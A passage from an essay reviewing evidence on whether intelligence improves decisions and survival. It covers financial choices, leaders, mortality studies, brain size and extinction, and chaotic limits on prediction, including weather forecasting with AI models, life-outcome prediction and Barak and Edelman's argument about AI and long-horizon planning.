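Controlling for intelligence is never perfect because a short reasoning test measures it with some error. The competence score may therefore partly reflect intelligence that the test missed. Intelligence and decision-making competence probably overlap a good deal on problems with clear answers and much less on questions about which people have strong convictions, including many that a town council votes on.

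### Loans, shares and wealth

Some real household financial decisions are clearly mistakes. *Cognitive Abilities and Household Financial Decision Making* (Agarwal and Mazumder, 2013) matched bank records with scores on an American military entrance test. Some customers had moved debt to a new credit card that charged a low rate on the transferred balance and a high rate on new purchases. Their payments went towards the transferred balance first, so the best strategy was to make all new purchases on a different card. Customers whose scores were one standard deviation higher were 24 percentage points more likely to work this out.

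Other customers had to estimate the value of their homes when applying for a loan, and a large enough error raised their interest rate. Customers who scored one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points less likely to make an error that large. Mathematics scores accounted for most of the advantage in both cases. These are large effects for everyday decisions, but the conditions favour intelligent people. The right answer depends on arithmetic, cardholders get a statement every month, and people have no emotional reason to prefer the wrong answer.

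*IQ and Stock Market Participation* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2011) compared share ownership with IQ scores from the Finnish army, which tests nearly every young man in the country. Men in the highest of nine score bands were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to own shares than those in the lowest, after allowing for income and wealth. Men with higher scores also spread their money over more shares and earned better returns for the risk they took. *IQ, Trading Behavior, and Performance* (2012), by the same economists, found that men with higher scores chose shares better and were less likely to hold on to losing ones. Not owning shares isn't always a mistake, since someone with expensive debts should usually pay them off first, so the differences in returns are stronger evidence of better decisions than the differences in ownership.

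If intelligent people handle money better, they should end up richer. *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) followed about 7,400 Americans into their forties and found that IQ correlated at 0.30 with income but only at 0.16 with wealth. After adjusting for other differences between people, it found no clear link between IQ and wealth. The adjustment may hide part of the effect, because intelligence could increase wealth through longer schooling, for example. But the small unadjusted correlation suggests that many intelligent people spend most of what they earn, or that inheritance, divorce and luck matter more than avoiding mistakes on a loan. Some intelligent people may also prefer spending to saving, which would be a difference in goals, not a bad decision.

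Intelligence is more strongly linked to job performance. Leutner and Chamorro-Premuzic (2018), in *Stronger Together*, cite reviews that put the correlation at about 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later lowered the estimate to about 0.3 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, arguing that earlier researchers had corrected too much for restriction of range. Job performance involves much more than making decisions, since good workers also have to learn quickly and avoid mistakes in routine tasks.

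### Presidents and chief executives

Leaders' decisions have much larger consequences, but it is harder to tell which were good. Simonton's (2018) *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* reviews three decades of his research on American presidents. To measure the presidents' personalities, one team took descriptions of them from biographical sources and removed identifying details. Other people then decided which adjectives from a standard list applied to each description. A statistical analysis grouped the adjectives into 14 traits, one of which Simonton called Intellectual Brilliance. Presidents scored highly on this trait if their descriptions suggested wide interests, curiosity, inventiveness, intelligence and wisdom.

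Among the 39 presidents from George Washington to Ronald Reagan, brilliance was the only one of 14 traits related to 846 experts' ratings of their performance, with a correlation of 0.56. The presidents' estimated IQs correlated with performance at only 0.31 to 0.34, so Simonton advises voters to look for brilliance and ignore IQ.

The IQ figures are too poor to support that comparison. They come from a 1926 study by Catharine Cox, who estimated the IQs of historical geniuses from records of how early they had developed. Only eight of her subjects were presidents, so Simonton estimated the others' IQs statistically from their scores for brilliance and openness to experience. Even the figure of 0.56 is uncertain, because it is based on only 39 presidents. If we treat them as a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.74.

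Hindsight is a more serious problem. The people choosing the adjectives didn't know which president they were reading about, but the biographers did, and they knew how his presidency had turned out. A biographer may call a president insightful because his war ended in victory. The experts who rated his performance knew the outcome too. This outcome bias would produce a correlation between brilliance and performance even if brilliant presidents made no better decisions than dull ones.

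Simonton considers whether a halo effect could explain why experts' ratings of different aspects of a presidency agree so closely. He argues that the experts aren't simply praising everything about the presidents they admire, because their ratings of character and integrity don't follow the rest. This is a fair reply, but the experts are still judging wisdom and accomplishment in hindsight.

The other predictors of a president's rating also cast doubt on it as a measure of how good his decisions were. Simonton accounts for 82% of the variance in the ratings with six facts about each president: his brilliance, his years in office, his years as a wartime leader, whether he was a war hero, whether his administration had scandals, and whether he was assassinated. Assassination raises a president's rating for reasons unlikely to involve the quality of his decisions. Without brilliance, the other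 five facts still account for 77% of the variance.

The choice of measure made a large difference in Simonton's earlier study of 342 European monarchs. Their rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with their rated leadership, but at only 0.13 with the number of notable events in their reigns. The raters knew who the monarchs were, which probably inflated the first figure. The second is less exposed to this bias because it uses a count of events in place of the leadership rating, but a quiet reign may be the result of excellent decisions.

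*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the scores of more than a million Swedish men on tests taken for military service at about 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, about the same level as doctors, and in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and traits such as emotional stability. The scores predate the executives' careers, so hindsight can't have affected them. But companies may value intelligence in their leaders for reasons other than good judgement. To find out whether the most intelligent executives make the best decisions, researchers would have to compare executives with each other and allow for the restricted range of their scores.

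## Do more intelligent people and species survive longer?

Survival is easier to measure than the quality of a decision, because a date of death doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. More intelligent people live longer on average. Foresight about health and danger probably explains part of this, but so do safer jobs and higher incomes, and some of the same genes may affect both intelligence and health. Among other species, animals with large brains settle more easily in new places. But large-brained mammals tend to breed slowly, which can make extinction more likely.

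### Scotland's children of 1936

On 4 June 1947, teachers across Scotland gave a 45-minute intelligence test to 70,805 children born in 1936, almost the whole age group. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) traced 66,616 of them through health-service and death records. About 45% of those in the lowest fifth of scores lived to 79, compared with about 65% of those in the highest fifth. The death rate fell at every step from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest, so the gap isn't due only to very low scorers.

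The researchers summarise this as a hazard ratio of 0.80 for each extra standard deviation of IQ, which means that at any given age, people with an IQ of 115 died at a rate about 20% lower than people with an IQ of 100. If that ratio held throughout life, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would outlive the other about 56% of the time. The pattern is much the same in other countries. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a summary of 16 studies that put the reduction at 24%.

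Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, broke the Scottish deaths down by cause.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio per extra standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Smoking-related cancers | 0.82 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
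| Suicide | 0.87 |
| Other cancers | 0.96 |

The suicide figure could be due to chance, and it combines a fairly clear link among men with none among women. The figure for other cancers is so close to 1 that intelligence hardly mattered. This counts against the idea that intelligent people have tougher bodies in every respect, since such bodies should also resist breast and prostate cancer. The strongest links are with diseases that smoking helps to cause.

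### Family background and adult jobs

Poverty could produce this pattern if it both lowered children's scores and shortened their lives. Calvin and colleagues had details of home life for 4,031 of the children. Adjusting for fathers' occupations, overcrowding and school absence weakened the links by only 7% to 26%, depending on the cause of death.

In *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample*, Iveson, Čukić and colleagues (2017) compared brothers and sisters, because three facts about a home can't capture everything about it. Siblings share their parents' income, their neighbourhood and most of what they eat as children. The study covered 727 of the children born in 1936 and 1,580 of their younger siblings, who took the same test at about 11. Within families, each extra standard deviation of IQ went with a hazard ratio for death of 0.79, compared with 0.76 before the researchers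 allowed for family. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but upbringing doesn't explain most of the link.

Adult circumstances explain more of the link between intelligence and survival. In a second Scottish study, which tested people in middle age, adjusting for smoking and adult social position weakened the links by 16% to 58%. Among 19,919 Swedes tested at 13, adjusting for social and economic circumstances, especially in adulthood, weakened the link considerably in men and almost removed it in women. Adjusting for education also tends to weaken the link substantially.

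Researchers disagree about how to interpret such adjustments. An intelligent boy in 1950s Scotland might pass his exams, take an office job and avoid the dust of mines and shipyards. If researchers compare him only with other office workers, they leave out the years of life he gained because his intelligence helped him get the job. But he may have wanted the job for its salary and never thought about dust. In that case, his intelligence lengthened his life without any foresight about his health.

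### Seeing danger coming

Smoking offers a better test of foresight, because its dangers became widely known during these people's lifetimes. Scientific American's *Research Confirms a Link between Intelligence and Life Expectancy* reports that in the Scottish data, IQ was unrelated to smoking in the 1930s and 1940s, but people with higher IQs were more likely to quit after the risks became known. *Intelligence in youth and health behaviours in middle age* cites a similar result from Denmark, where men who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence at 18 had one-third lower odds of smoking at 51 and 38% higher odds of having quit.

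This timing is hard to explain by tougher bodies or better childhoods, which would not start to affect smoking just when doctors published their findings. It also suggests that the foresight was limited. More intelligent smokers in 1940 apparently didn't work out for themselves that cigarettes would kill them, but they were better at using that prediction once researchers had made it.

Genetic studies disagree about whether intelligence itself reduces smoking. *Mendelian randomisation analysis of the effect of educational attainment and cognitive ability* used the method that Dawson applied to life expectancy. Cognitive ability seemed to reduce smoking when analysed alone, but not once the analysis included education, which did reduce smoking. *Can Intelligence Affect Alcohol-, Smoking-, and Physical Activity-Related Behaviors?* found that intelligence makes people less likely to smoke and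 more likely to quit. Smokers also have to act on what they know. In *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life*, which followed more than 21,000 British people, childhood self-control predicted adult smoking better than cognitive ability did.

Avoiding an accident often depends on noticing a hazard in time. More than a million Swedish men took an IQ test at about 18, and researchers followed them for an average of 23 years. Men in the lowest of four score groups were nearly six times as likely to die of poisoning as men in the highest, and more than four times as likely to die in a fire. They were about three times as likely to drown or die in a fall, and twice as likely to die in a road accident. Differences in social position explained little of this. Foresight is a natural explanation, but differences in reaction speed and heavy drinking could also contribute.

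Intelligence can also lead people into danger. According to The Psychologist, girls in Aberdeen who scored one standard deviation lower than others on a 1932 test were only 71% as likely to live to 76, compared with 83% for boys. The gap seems to have been smaller for boys because those who died on active service in the Second World War had a high average IQ. More intelligent Swedish men have also been more likely to get skin cancer. Calvin and colleagues found no significant link in Scotland, perhaps because their subjects grew up before cheap flights to hot countries.

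### Twins and reaction times

Some genes might help build both a good brain and a healthy body. Arden, Luciano and colleagues tested this with twins from the United States, Sweden and Denmark in *The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic* (2015). Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If such genes explain why intelligent people live longer, the more intelligent twin should tend to outlive the other in fraternal pairs but not in identical pairs.

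Arden and colleagues found roughly that. Among fraternal twins, a difference in intelligence of one standard deviation was associated with a difference in lifespan of 0.25 standard deviations. Among identical twins the figure was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Using a model based on these results, they calculated that genes account for 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan.

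The 95% figure is less certain than it looks. The model implied a correlation of 0.32 between intelligence and lifespan, but the correlation in the data was only 0.12. Most of the evidence came from Danish twins who were tested at an average age of 76, when low scores can reflect years of mental decline. The American twins were tested as young recruits, and the brighter twin outlived the other no more often than expected by chance. Identical twins also have similar scores, and much of the difference between them may be measurement error. If one twin scores three points lower because he slept badly the night before, there is no reason to expect him to die sooner.

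A genetic link between intelligence and lifespan could also involve foresight, since genes that raise intelligence might lengthen life by making people more likely to heed a warning about smoking. Arden and colleagues accept that genes may work through healthy choices or higher incomes. *What genome-wide association studies reveal* (Deary, Harris and Hill, 2019) reports modest genetic correlations between intelligence and many aspects of health, but its authors consider the causes poorly understood.

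Findings on reaction time are harder to explain by foresight. In one study described by Scientific American, people pressed one of four keys depending on which digit appeared on a screen. Once the researchers adjusted for speed on this task, IQ no longer predicted death. Pressing a key requires no understanding of health risks, so the result suggests that intelligence tests partly measure how well the nervous system works. But illness can slow people's reactions long before it kills them, so reaction time may predict death partly because some people with slow reactions are already ill.

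### Large brains in new places

Biologists usually compare species by brain size relative to body size, a rough stand-in for intelligence. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* describes the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which holds that variable and unpredictable environments favour larger brains. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow, but it lets an animal respond to a hard winter or a missing food source with new behaviour.

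People have tested this, mostly unintentionally, by moving animals to places where their species had never lived. The ecologist Daniel Sol and his colleagues found that birds with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to establish themselves there. *Smart Moves* reports the same for amphibians and reptiles in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions. In the seventh, Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, possibly because food is scarce there and a large brain needs too much energy.

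Species introductions are useful evidence because the animals' brain size evolved before they arrived. When a species has lived somewhere for a long time, it is harder to tell whether its brain size evolved before or after it got there. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared more than 1,200 species and found that brains are larger relative to body size where conditions vary more. These birds may have evolved larger brains after moving to seasonal regions, or larger brains may have allowed them to move there. Grouse survive the same harsh winters with small brains, so a large brain is not the only way to cope.

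*Behavioral flexibility* reviews work by Sol and colleagues which found that birds with larger brains for their body size also have lower adult death rates. Longer lives could favor larger brains, rather than larger brains lengthening lives, because a brain that takes years to grow and train is more useful to an animal that will live long enough to use it.

None of this requires much foresight. A bird in an unfamiliar place can try one seed after another until it finds one it can eat, without predicting which will be edible. This kind of flexibility works when mistakes are small and the animal can try again.

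### Slow breeding and extinction

A large brain can help each animal survive while making its species more vulnerable. Growing the brain takes a long pregnancy and a long period of feeding, so mothers produce fewer young. If hunters kill half of a population that can grow by 20% a year, it will recover in about four years. At 2% a year, recovery takes about 35 years, and the hunters may return before then.

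Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues reported in 2016 that large brains indirectly raise mammals' risk of extinction. They used path analysis, which starts from a diagram with an arrow for each proposed cause. One diagram might have an arrow from brain size to length of pregnancy and another from length of pregnancy to extinction risk, but no arrow directly from brain size to extinction risk. If that diagram is right, species with equally long pregnancies should face equal risks, whatever their brain size. Researchers test the predictions of several rival diagrams against the data and keep the diagrams that fit.

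They then estimate the strength of each arrow and multiply the strengths along the route. For example, if one extra standard deviation of brain size lengthens pregnancy by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of pregnancy raises risk by 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Researchers must also allow for ancestry. Dozens of dolphin species have large brains and long pregnancies because their common ancestor did, so they aren't dozens of independent pieces of evidence.

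*phylopath*, a paper introducing software for these calculations, repeats the analysis and also concludes that mammals with larger brains are more vulnerable, mainly because they have longer pregnancies and wean later. It finds no strong evidence that brain size has any direct effect. Other studies support similar links separately. In *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, larger brains were clearly correlated only with smaller litters. In *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran*, species with smaller litters faced a higher risk, although vulnerability to hunting mattered more.

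*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, however, found that species with larger brains for their size were more likely to survive. It compared living mammals with those that died out in roughly the last hundred thousand years, such as the giant ground sloths, and found no support for the idea that slow breeding caused the extinctions. Its advantage over *phylopath* is that it uses actual extinctions rather than the estimated vulnerability of living species.

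The dangers species face may also have changed. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* found that species with larger brains were at higher risk of extinction, both overall and from hunting, farming and building. The overall model also included generation time, so slow breeding may not fully explain the link. Flexibility may help an ape find new food after a drought, but it helps little when people clear the forest and shoot the apes that remain.

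### Mayr and Sagan

*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) is about whether to search for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr, a biologist, thought the search hopeless, partly because he doubted that evolution favours high intelligence. He wrote that of perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one became intelligent enough to found a civilisation, whereas useful adaptations such as eyes have evolved independently scores of times. He concluded that either natural selection doesn't favour high intelligence or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

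These two explanations have opposite implications for survival. If high intelligence is merely difficult to acquire, it could be enormously useful to any species that gets it. We can't tell from Mayr's count which explanation is right. He also pointed out that millions of species survive without high intelligence, which proves that it isn't necessary for survival but leaves open whether it would help.

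The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and saw a trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. Other things are rarely equal, since brains need energy and time to grow, and foresight wouldn't help an oak escape a storm because it can't move. The fossil trend is also weak evidence that intelligence helps species survive. Life began without brains, so the intelligence of the smartest living species would tend to rise over time even if intelligence changed at random.

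Sagan put the chance of an asteroid impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century, and argued that only civilisations able to detect and deflect asteroids last for long. Since that takes radio technology, he expected long-lived civilisations to have it. Mayr objected that a civilisation wouldn't learn electronics by surviving one impact. But Sagan's conclusion would still follow if impacts only eliminated civilisations that lacked the technology.

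Asteroids would eliminate undefended civilisations very slowly. At Sagan's rate, a civilisation without any defence has a 95% chance of lasting 10,000 years, roughly the period in which Mayr counts at least 20 human civilisations. Its chance of lasting a million years is under 1%. All but one of Mayr's 20 civilisations lacked radio, and none fell to an asteroid. Over 10,000 years, war and other human causes matter far more than asteroids, and Sagan noted that the civilisation with radio telescopes also leads in weapons.

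Both men were also reasoning from a single technological species. Mayr treated Earth as 50 billion attempts with one success. Sagan replied that it could equally be counted as one planet with one success, achieved with billions of years to spare, and that Mayr couldn't use the example of Earth only when it suited him. Mayr's count is unreliable because species aren't separate attempts. They share ancestors, and the first to build a civilisation may prevent others from doing so. Counting planets is also unreliable, because anyone doing the counting must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. Sagan conceded that his own arguments weren't compelling, which was why he wanted to listen for signals.

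We can infer little about a species' foresight even from how long it has lasted. Mayr guessed that an average species lasts about 100,000 years, and dated the large human brain to less than 300,000 years ago. Cyanobacteria have kept almost the same form for about a billion years without predicting anything. Survival is evidence of foresight only when some individuals or groups act before a danger reaches them and outlast others who faced the same danger but didn't act. Scots who gave up cigarettes after the warnings nearly meet this condition. A civilisation that deflected an asteroid would fully meet it, since nobody can learn to avoid such an impact by trial and error.

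## How far ahead can any predictor see?

Astronomers can often calculate where an asteroid will be decades from now, so a civilisation could hope to deflect one. Nobody can calculate whether it will rain on a given town in three weeks, although air obeys the same laws of motion as asteroids. The main difference is how fast small errors grow. In some systems they grow so fast that no predictor, however intelligent, could see far ahead. This limits what intelligence can achieve, but an agent able to intervene can often get what it wants without a long forecast.

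### How errors grow

A system is chaotic when small differences between two starting states grow exponentially. Suppose forecasters know today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and the error in their forecast doubles every day. The error will be 0.2 degrees tomorrow and 3.2 degrees after five days. If they can tolerate an error of up to 3.2 degrees, they can forecast five days ahead. A thermometer twice as accurate would give them one more day, and one ten times as accurate would give them 3.3 more days.

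In general, an error that starts at δ and grows at a rate λ is δe^(λt) after a time t. It reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ, after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) derives a version of this formula. Ganguly also argues that an agent can't, in general, work out its own horizon, but only sketches a proof.

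A more intelligent predictor can reduce the initial error δ by designing better instruments or by inferring more from the same readings. It can also correct mistakes in its model of the system. But the rate of error growth, λ, is a property of the system, and the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of δ, so every tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* uses this reasoning to claim that exponential growth in knowledge may bring only linear growth in the ability to predict.

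In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, and travels at least L = 5 cm between bounces. If two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit the first disk at slightly different points, where the angle of its surface differs by at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths then diverge by at least twice that angle, 2d/R. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R = 5d apart, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

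If we know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball we expect to hit the centre of a disk might miss it completely. The table shows how many bounces pass before the error reaches 2 cm.

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
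| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre (a thousandth of a micrometre) | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Precision beyond the last row wouldn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence might predict better than people after eight bounces, if it could design better cameras and machine the table more precisely, but that it couldn't predict beyond 12. The real limit is probably lower, since the calculation leaves out errors in the ball's speed and the imperfections of a real table.

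In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson point out that people can often predict a chaotic system's statistics even when they can't predict what it will do at a particular moment. A council can't know which day a river will flood ten years from now, but it can use rainfall records to estimate roughly how many floods to expect in a decade, and it needs only that number to decide how high to build the banks. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably, which makes past records a poor guide.

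### Two weeks of weather

Weather is the best-measured case because forecasters can check their predictions every day. According to Bauer (2015), forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the useful range at about ten days, up from seven days 30 years earlier. By convention, a forecast is useful while its predicted pattern of highs and lows correlates at 0.6 or more with the real one. Computing power grew exponentially over the same decades. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress was linear because the problem also gets exponentially harder with each extra day.

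To test how much further forecasts could go, Zhang and colleagues then ran a model they assumed to be perfect from starting states that differed by only a tenth of today's measurement error. After 15 days, the runs differed from one another about as much as randomly chosen weather for the time of year. One run that began on 24 December 2015 predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States. Northern Europe actually had a cold surge, and most of the United States had normal temperatures. The researchers conclude that measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, to about two weeks.

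In the atmosphere, smaller errors seem to grow faster. An error about a single gust spreads to a thundercloud much sooner than an error about the cloud spreads to a whole storm system. Each tenfold improvement would therefore add less time than the one before, whereas if errors always grew at the same rate, each would add another five days, without end. Suppose the first improvement adds five days, the second 2.5, and each later one half as much as the one before. Together they would never add more than ten days, however many there were. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it is why many of them believe a fixed limit exists. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, a 2026 paper on AI weather models, states the conventional view that no model, whatever its design, can forecast the details of day-to-day weather beyond such a limit.

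Two recent lines of research with AI weather models have complicated this view. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI model trained on decades of weather records. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer tests, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33. The adjustments were typically no larger than meteorologists' errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

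This method can't give anyone a month's warning of a flood, because it requires knowing the weather that the forecast is meant to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and claim only that such starting states exist. Even that is uncertain, because some of the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements. When the researchers gave the same starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days of weather stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 resembles a new one started that day, which would be useful for another ten days or so anyway.

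A second difficulty is that AI weather models seem to lack the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but that very small errors grew too slowly at first. If the butterfly effect sets the limit on forecasts of the real atmosphere, we can't find that limit with a model that lacks it. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small errors may matter less to large weather systems than meteorologists have thought.

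Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast-changing features of the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather's versions include one that forecasts in 24-hour steps and one that forecasts in one-hour steps. Tiny errors grew much more realistically in the one-hour version, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. The one-hour version also has to chain 24 times as many steps, which could add errors. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a much simpler artificial system, where networks trained on only the large, slow variables made errors about seven times smaller than networks trained on everything.

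Their explanation is that a network can learn the average effect of small features on large ones without tracking the small features, whose errors would soon ruin the forecast. So a more complete model of a system can be worse at predicting what people care about, much as the more flexible polynomials were worse at predicting London's temperatures. They think that leaving out the small features may cause other problems, perhaps including the models' trouble with extremes that have no precedent in their data, which are the events a town most needs to foresee.

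Other AI models fail in different ways when run for much longer. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models for a simulated year and found that some became numerically unstable, drifted from realistic conditions or failed to reproduce the seasons.

This does not overturn the two-week limit for real forecasts, but it is a reason to be cautious about estimates of such limits. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures after training on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. It may have been right about that method, but the AI models use a better one that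 needs far less data.

### Predicting people's lives

Nobody has equations for a person's life like the ones physicists have for air. The 2017 Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict lives from data alone. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the challenge used data from a study in which more than 4,200 American families were interviewed six times over 15 years. Researchers had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had struggled to afford basic needs. They submitted 160 models, some based on standard statistics and some on machine learning.

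The researchers had an unusual amount of information. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (2018), which describes one set of winning entries, says they received about 12,000 facts about each household, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received the outcomes for 2,121 households, and the organisers tested the models on other households.

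The results were poor. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models explained about 23% of the variance in material hardship, 19% in grades, and at most 6% in each of the other four outcomes. When a model explains 23% of the variance, its typical error is about 12% smaller than it would be if you predicted the average for everyone (√0.77 ≈ 0.88). At 6%, the error is about 3% smaller. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) also describes the best models as only slightly better than predicting the average.

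To learn why, a team of 16 researchers went back to 40 of the families and conducted 114 interviews, described in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They distinguish two sources of error. Learning error occurs when a model hasn't found the best rule for turning the available facts into a prediction. A better method or data from more families could reduce it. Irreducible error would remain even with the best rule, because two families with identical answers can still turn out differently. For example, one child might meet an inspiring teacher at 12, three years after the last interview available to the models.

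The distinction matters because greater intelligence can reduce only learning error, unless it also leads someone to collect different facts. The challenge couldn't separate the two sources of error. With six times as many facts as families to learn from, even a very good method might miss the best rule. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises the possibility that lives are inherently unpredictable over the six years between the last facts and the outcomes, but it also discusses how much of the data was missing. Still, trying many clever methods on the same data, across 160 models, didn't help much. The Dutch researchers have set up a similar challenge on predicting who will have children. It combines a survey with official registers and may help show how much such predictions improve with better data.

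### Politics beyond a year

World politics can seemingly be predicted further ahead than the weather or pinball, but not as far ahead as asteroids. Superforecasters did better at 300 days than other contestants did at 100. If errors about politics grew as they do in the horizon formula, seeing three times as far would require a far smaller starting error. Someone who began with an error a tenth of the tolerable size would have to reduce it to a thousandth of the tolerable size. Nobody can learn that much more about the world in a few hours of reading a day. More likely, the other contestants judged poorly and were well short of any limit set by politics itself, although some of the gap may reflect which questions superforecasters chose to answer and when.

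That leaves plenty of room for better forecasts within a year, but we can conclude little from it about forecasts for ten years ahead. Tetlock advises would-be superforecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions so unpredictable that even sophisticated models do no better than chance, and to focus on the "Goldilocks zone" in between. A council planning a dam can't skip the question of how many people will live in the valley in 50 years, even if nobody can predict it.

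### When people react to the forecast

Forecasts don't affect whether it rains, but people change their plans when they hear a prediction. Suppose a share trades at £100, and traders learn that it will be worth £120 in a month. They will buy now and push the price up until it is close to £120, leaving little of the predicted rise for the coming month. After that, only unexpected news will move the price. The economist Paul Samuelson proved in 1965 that, under certain assumptions, prices in a market that anticipates the future well must fluctuate randomly.

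Price changes are therefore hard to predict partly because so many intelligent people are trying to predict them. Once people notice a pattern, they trade on it until it disappears, which is why AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Real markets don't remove every pattern at once, since the Finnish men with high IQs did choose shares better than other investors. But they would have had no advantage if everyone had chosen shares equally well, even though prices would then have reflected the companies' prospects more accurately.

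Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. For example, a smuggler might cross one of two bridges each night while a guard has time to watch only one. If the smuggler prefers the nearer bridge, an observant guard will catch him most nights. But if he realizes that this habit gets him caught and starts choosing by coin toss, no guard, however intelligent, can catch him more than half the time on average. This limit comes from the smuggler's deliberate randomness rather than from chaos or poor measurements.

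A forecast that changes people's behaviour can still be correct if the forecaster allows for their reaction. Suppose 1,500 drivers plan to use the road across the dam on a holiday, but for every two cars in the published forecast, one driver stays at home. If the forecaster announces 1,500 cars, only 750 will come. If she announces 1,000, then 500 drivers will stay at home and 1,000 will come, as forecast. To predict the effect of her own announcement, she has to know how people respond to forecasts as well as how many want to travel.

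### Do these limits make intelligence less useful?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”*, argue that extra intelligence brings smaller gains as a plan's time horizon gets longer. A sophisticated model can easily beat a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but a month ahead, both do about as well as the historical average. They think companies and countries behave similarly, because they involve many unpredictable people who affect each other. So they expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer, whose designs others can test straight away, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail.

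They add that long plans are hard to learn from. If an AI system learns by trial and error and is rewarded only at the end of a task, every step that could lead to a dead end makes the reward rarer. With a 10% chance of a dead end at each step, the system would finish a 10-step task about 35% of the time but a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time.

Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army as evidence about people. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, lawyers and judges 0.9, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and accurate thinking were the key to leading a company or a country, we should expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They doubt that companies are choosing badly, given how much companies pay their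 chief executives.

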